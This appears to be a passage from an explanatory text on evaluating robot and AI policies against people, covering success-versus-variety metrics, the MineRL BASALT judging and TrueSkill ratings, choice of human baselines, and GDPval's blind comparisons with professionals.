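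Trials on real robots often have too few runs to measure both success rate and variety of strategies well. Datres and colleagues ran two policies 20 times each on their surgical robot, which could grasp a piece of bowel in two ways. One policy succeeded 19 times with a conditional entropy of 1.00, and the other succeeded 16 times with an entropy of 0.76. The lower entropy fits a split of 14 runs to 4. A policy with no preference would produce a split at least that uneven about 3% of the time, so the split is some evidence of a real imbalance. The difference of three successes could easily be due to chance.

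Researchers can also make a method look better by reporting its best success rate and its best variety from different settings. *Inner Speech as Behavior Guides* (2026) keeps the settings distinct by naming two versions of its method, one tuned for success and one for entropy, and reporting both measures for each on D3IL tasks. It also notes that a competing method's high entropy in stacking a third box may come from random actions, since it rarely succeeded with the first two.

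Measuring both success and variety matters more when a policy is trained for success after imitation. *Behavioral Mode Discovery for Fine-tuning Multimodal Generative Policies* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning, which adjusts a policy to earn more reward, often narrows the policy to a few strategies. The paper's method adds a reward for keeping the strategies distinct and in use. In the paper's tests, this method preserved more variety than ordinary fine-tuning, with equal or higher success.

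## People as judges and as the comparison group

A program can check whether a nut is on its rod, but not whether a waterfall is beautiful or a report is persuasive. When a program can't score the work, evaluators use people, either to judge what the model did or to do the same task and set the standard it has to match. Many evaluations do both by asking judges to compare the model's work with a person's. The result depends on which people take part in either role.

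### Judging in pairs

*The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (2021) set four tasks in the video game Minecraft whose reward functions its organisers expected to be hard to write. Players had to find a cave, build a waterfall and photograph it, build a pen and lure two animals into it, or build a house in the style of a village. A paragraph of plain English defined each task, and the judges worked from it too.

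Entrants also received human demonstrations. For the 2022 contest, 20 hired players and three organisers recorded nearly 14,000 videos, as Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues report in *BEDD* (2023).

1. Every agent attempted each task in the same set of Minecraft worlds, and so did two human players.
2. A website showed a judge two videos from the same starting point, labelled only "left player" and "right player".
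3. The judge answered factual questions, such as whether the player made a waterfall, and comparative ones, such as who chose the better place for it.
4. The judge then chose the better player overall or called a draw, and gave reasons in at least 100 characters.

The judges were 65 crowd workers who had passed a quiz on Minecraft. After removing 417 poor answers, the organisers had 3,049 comparisons, which cost them about $15,000.

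The website picked the pairs that would most reduce the uncertainty in the ratings. Agents therefore faced different opponents, and an agent's share of wins would partly reflect how strong those opponents were. TrueSkill, a rating system for games, corrects for this. It describes each player's skill by a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, where a large $\sigma$ means that the skill is still uncertain. Performance in a single comparison varies around skill with standard deviation $\beta$. Leaving draws aside, the means of the winner $w$ and the loser $l$ change like this:

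$$\mu_w \leftarrow \mu_w + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{c}\,v, \qquad \mu_l \leftarrow \mu_l - \frac{\sigma_l^2}{c}\,v, \qquad c^2 = 2\beta^2 + \sigma_w^2 + \sigma_l^2$$

The factor $v$ is larger when the result is more surprising. It is 0.80 if the winner and loser had equal means, 1.53 if the winner's mean was lower by $c$, and 0.29 if it was higher by $c$. Each result also shrinks both standard deviations.

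With TrueSkill's usual settings, a newcomer starts with a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of 8.3, and $\beta$ is 4.2. If the newcomer beats an established agent with the same mean and a standard deviation of 1, the newcomer gains 5.4 points and the established agent loses 0.08. Under Elo, the older rating system from chess, the loser gives up exactly as many points as the winner gains. Milani and colleagues preferred TrueSkill partly because it adjusts new agents' ratings faster and includes the uncertainty in each rating.

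These are some of the 2022 ratings from Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback*:

| Player | Cave | Waterfall | Animal pen | House | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second human | 2.52 | 2.42 | 2.46 | 2.34 | 2.43 |
| First human | 1.94 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 2.28 | 2.17 |
| GoUp (winning team) | 0.31 | 1.21 | 0.28 | 1.11 | 0.73 |
| UniTeam (second place) | 0.56 | −0.10 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
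| Behaviour cloning | −0.43 | −0.23 | −0.19 | −0.42 | −0.32 |
| Random actions | −1.80 | −1.29 | −1.14 | −1.16 | −1.35 |

For each task, the organisers took the ratings of all the players they had ranked, most of whom are not shown here, subtracted the average and divided by the spread. A score of 0 means average for this contest, and the same player would score lower in a stronger field. The 2022 agents were far behind the two humans in the table, but both humans were expert players who co-wrote *BEDD*, so the table doesn't show how the agents compared with ordinary players. The two humans were also not a sample of the people who recorded the demonstrations.

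The overall rating also leaves out how an agent won. GoUp made waterfalls almost as reliably as the humans but did worse at choosing a place and taking the picture. The random agent did well on one question: which player harmed the village least.

### Which is better and which is human

The judges also said which player seemed more human-like. The policy that does best on this question may not do best on the one about quality. Suppose one robot policy copies the five drivers exactly, and another always passes neatly on the left. A judge compares one run of a policy with one run by a randomly chosen driver, and prefers a crossing without contact to a collision.

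| | Exact copy | Always left |
|---|---|---|
| Judge prefers the robot's run | 7.4% | 8% |
| Judge calls a tie | 85.3% | 92% |
| Judge prefers the person's run | 7.4% | 0% |
| Judge can pick out the person from one run each | 50% | 54% |
| Judge can pick out the person from ten runs each | 50% | Nearly always |

The last two rows assume a judge who treats collisions as a sign that the player is human and knows that people pass on both sides. With one run each, the judge can hardly tell the always-left policy from a person, because a single left turn looks like Ana's. Ten runs from the five people would all go left only about once in a thousand times. A human-likeness test that shows one video per player therefore can't detect a policy that has lost most of the group's variety.

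*Navigation Turing Test (NTT)* (2021) focused on whether agents navigate a three-dimensional game world like humans, and found that a high success rate was not enough to make their movement look human. Human judges could be very accurate but were slow, so the paper also trained an automated judge. This judge agreed closely with people when it compared human players with the leading agents of the time, but it may agree less on better imitations, which differ less from human play.

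Judges sometimes confuse how well a player did the task with how human it seemed. One BASALT judge explained a verdict on an animal pen by writing that the losing player "did nothing and still behaved like a bot". But an agent can win without imitating people. GoUp, for example, built its houses with fixed sequences of actions that its engineers wrote by hand.

A newer approach uses no judges. *CogGym* (2026) runs AI models on experiments from more than 30 cognitive science laboratories and compares their answers with those of the human participants, including how much the answers vary. It converts each experiment into a common format that can be given to a model or to new participants online. The standard is what people did rather than anyone's idea of how a human ought to behave.

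### Which people supply the human score

Suppose ten people take a test and score 52, 55, 58, 60, 61, 63, 66, 70, 78 and 88. A model scores 68.

| Compared with | Human score | Does the model pass? |
|---|---|---|
| The median person | 62 | Yes |
| The average | 65.1 | Yes |
| The third-best person | 70 | No |
| The best of ten | 88 | No |

"Human-level" could describe the first two rows, and "below human experts" might describe the last. The best score also depends on how many people the researchers recruit. If scores in a population follow a bell curve with a mean of 65 and a standard deviation of 10, the best of 10 people will score about 80 on average, the best of 100 about 90, and the best of 1,000 about 97. Luck also inflates the top score, as it does for the best demonstrator. The median does not tend to rise as more people are recruited, but with ten people it is typically off by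 about 4 points, which is more than the gap between this model and the population's true median.

**Expertise.** Recruiting different people can change the human score more than any choice of statistic. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 science questions included in the list of tests in Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, experts with PhDs score 65%, while skilled non-experts score 34% even with access to the web. A model that scored 50% would beat the non-experts but not the experts. Leading models now outscore both groups. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) lists a score of 94.6% for the company's strongest model at the time.

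**Effort.** People who are bored or badly paid may score below their ability, which makes a model look better by comparison. *ChatBench* (2025) ran two pilot studies in which people answered maths questions alone or with a chatbot, one with a financial incentive and one without. The group with the incentive had higher average accuracy in 19 of 27 comparisons. If incentives made no difference and the comparisons were independent, that group would lead in 19 or more about 3% of the time. The comparisons overlap, so the evidence is weaker than that, and the gains were small.

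Pay also affects who takes part. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026) advises researchers to decide first what the payment is for, then set a base rate that reflects the task's difficulty and the expertise it needs, and check in a pilot study whether participants find it fair. A pilot would have shown the BASALT organisers that they had overestimated how long each comparison would take. They budgeted 15 minutes per comparison at $15 an hour, but judges took about five minutes on average, so the real rate was nearly $44 an hour.

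**Equal conditions.** A person and a model may take the same test under different rules. *Program synthesis performance constrained by non-linear spatial relations* (2019) examines a visual puzzle test on which people seemed to do better than machines. People saw images one at a time and succeeded once they classified seven in a row correctly. Machines trained on up to 10,000 images and were then scored on their accuracy on new ones. A machine that is right 90% of the time scores 90% under this rule, but in a long enough series it will almost certainly get seven in a row right, which would count as full success for a person. The paper therefore converts each machine's accuracy into its probability of passing the human test.

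*On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) draws on an earlier distinction between performance and competence to argue that a low score may reflect the task's design rather than what the person or machine can do.

It isn't always clear which conditions are equal for people and models. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 puzzle environments without instructions. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it with the organisers' standard software and 99.9% with software that let it carry its earlier reasoning from one request to the next, according to an October 2026 report by EconoTimes. In the second setup, it used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels. People also remember their earlier reasoning as they play, so the second setup is arguably closer to the conditions they were tested under. The two runs also used different reasoning settings, so memory may not explain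 the whole difference in scores.

Readers can allow for such differences only if they know about them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, calls for reports to state the number of human participants, their qualifications, how the researchers recruited them and what resources they could use. Reports should also describe any differences between the human test and the model's. If a report summarizes human performance with anything other than the mean or the measure used for the model, it has to justify that choice, so readers would see a switch from the median to the best of ten.

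### Blind comparison with professionals

*GDPval*, a benchmark from OpenAI, uses people both as judges and as the comparison group. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) recruited professionals from 44 occupations to write tasks based on their own work and to supply the finished product, such as a legal memo, a spreadsheet or a slide deck. The professionals had 14 years of experience on average and had passed an interview and a quiz. Fewer than 10% of applicants were accepted. A typical task took them about seven hours.

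Other professionals in the same occupation then compared the person's work with a model's, without being told which was which. On the 220 tasks that OpenAI released, three graders judged each of three attempts by every model, and each comparison took over an hour on average. The blinding was imperfect because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name.

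To measure agreement, Patwardhan and colleagues gave each verdict a value $h$ of 1 if the grader preferred the model, 0 if the grader preferred the person and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between two graders is the average of

$$1 - |h_1 - h_2|$$

and it came to 71%. Two graders who tossed coins would reach 50%, and two who chose at random among all three verdicts would reach 56%, so the graders shared a standard but applied it loosely. They agreed more about weak models, whose work was easier to tell from a professional's.

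The best model in 2025, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. This looks like near-parity, but the measure counts ties in the model's favour. If two sources of work are equally good and graders call a share $t$ of comparisons ties, each wins half of the rest, so the score at parity is

$$\frac{1-t}{2} + t = \frac{1+t}{2}$$

When 10% of comparisons are ties, a model exactly as good as the people it is compared with wins or ties 55% of the time. In the table of the five drivers, most comparisons are ties, so the exact copy wins or ties 92.6% of the time against the people it copies.

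Graders who can't tell good work from bad would also produce a win rate near 50%, but they would do so for every model. These graders preferred the older GPT-4o's work to the professional's in only 12.5% of comparisons, so they could tell the difference.

Parity on GDPval means a grader is as likely to prefer the model's work as the work of one carefully selected professional. It doesn't mean the model matches the best person in the occupation or can do the whole job. The tasks come with full instructions and allow no questions, and GPT-5 did worse when the researchers cut the instructions to 42% of their length. The professionals may also have had an advantage, since they had written the tasks and knew what they were looking for.

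Scores had risen quickly by April 2026, when OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reported wins or ties of 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If GPT-5.5 won only as often as it lost, about 70% of its comparisons would have to be ties. For Gemini, the figure would be only about 35%, which is within the range of draws in BASALT, so the tie rate matters more for judging Gemini's result.

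The human reference has since become less prominent. OpenAI gave no wins-or-ties figure for GPT-5.6 in July 2026. It instead reported a rating on GDPval-AA, in which the testing company Artificial Analysis compares models with one another on GDPval tasks. Artificial Analysis sets the scale by giving DeepSeek V4.1 Flash a rating of 1600. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866, which on the usual Elo scale means that judges would prefer its work to DeepSeek's about 82% of the time. The rating ranks models well, but it can't show how they compare with people because no professional is rated on the same scale. EconoTimes reported that the announcement of GPT-6 Astra had no GDPval score.

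### When the judges disagree

Using judges doesn't solve the problem that demonstrators have no common standard, because judges differ too, and the result depends on which judges are chosen. If da Silva's two parents judge a fast driving style against a slow one, each style gets half the votes, although neither parent thinks the styles are equally good.

The preferences of three judges may not combine into a single ranking of three policies. Suppose the first judge ranks the policies P, Q, R from best to worst, the second ranks them Q, R, P, and the third ranks them R, P, Q. Then P beats Q, Q beats R, and R beats P, each by two votes to one. TrueSkill gives each policy a single number, so it can't represent this cycle and would rate all three about equally.

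Readers of published studies often can't tell how serious the disagreement was. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) reviewed human evaluations in language research from 2023 to 2025 and found that papers often omitted important details, including how far judges agreed and what instructions they received. The review counted an item as reported if a paper mentioned it at all, so the real gaps are probably larger. It also found a rapid shift towards using human verdicts to check automated judges. Any bias in the human panel can then pass into the automated judge and affect every score it gives.

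Judging is still useful when judges disagree, but an evaluator should report the spread between judges along with the average verdict. Suppose ten judges each make ten comparisons, and the model wins 60 of the 100. If every judge has the same 60% chance of preferring the model, the result has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. If six judges always prefer the model and four never do, the evaluator has learned only the tastes of ten people, and the standard error for the population they came from is about 15 points. In BASALT, around ten workers gave more than 100 answers each, so this small group gave at least a third of the answers. TrueSkill's uncertainty doesn't account for differences in their tastes.

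The evaluator also has to say whose judgement counts, because averaging people's ratings doesn't decide whose ratings to include. GDPval uses judges from the same occupation as the task, and BASALT uses people who know Minecraft. Both choices are sensible, but a lawyer's client might value a memo for different reasons than another lawyer would. If the client's view matters most, clients should be the judges, or the evaluator should report the two groups' ratings separately.

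Judges may disagree because some made a factual error or because their preferences differ. If a judge missed that a player made a waterfall, a second look or more judges can correct the mistake, but adding judges won't settle which waterfall is more beautiful. BASALT's questionnaire helps here because it has separate questions about facts and preferences.

GDPval's overall verdicts combine layout and accuracy. Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on layout and GPT-5 on accuracy. Prompting GPT-5 to check its files and formatting, along with some changes to its software, improved its results. The prompting alone raised its win rate by 5 percentage points.

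Patwardhan and colleagues separated error from preference more directly by asking new graders to review comparisons that GPT-5 had lost. The new graders preferred the model's work about 23% of the time. They rated it bad or catastrophic about 29% of the time, and catastrophic about 3% of the time. The most common rating was that the work was acceptable but weaker than the professional's. A manager deciding whether to use the model needs these figures more than the win rate. The manager also needs the same figures for the professionals' losing work, which the study did not collect.
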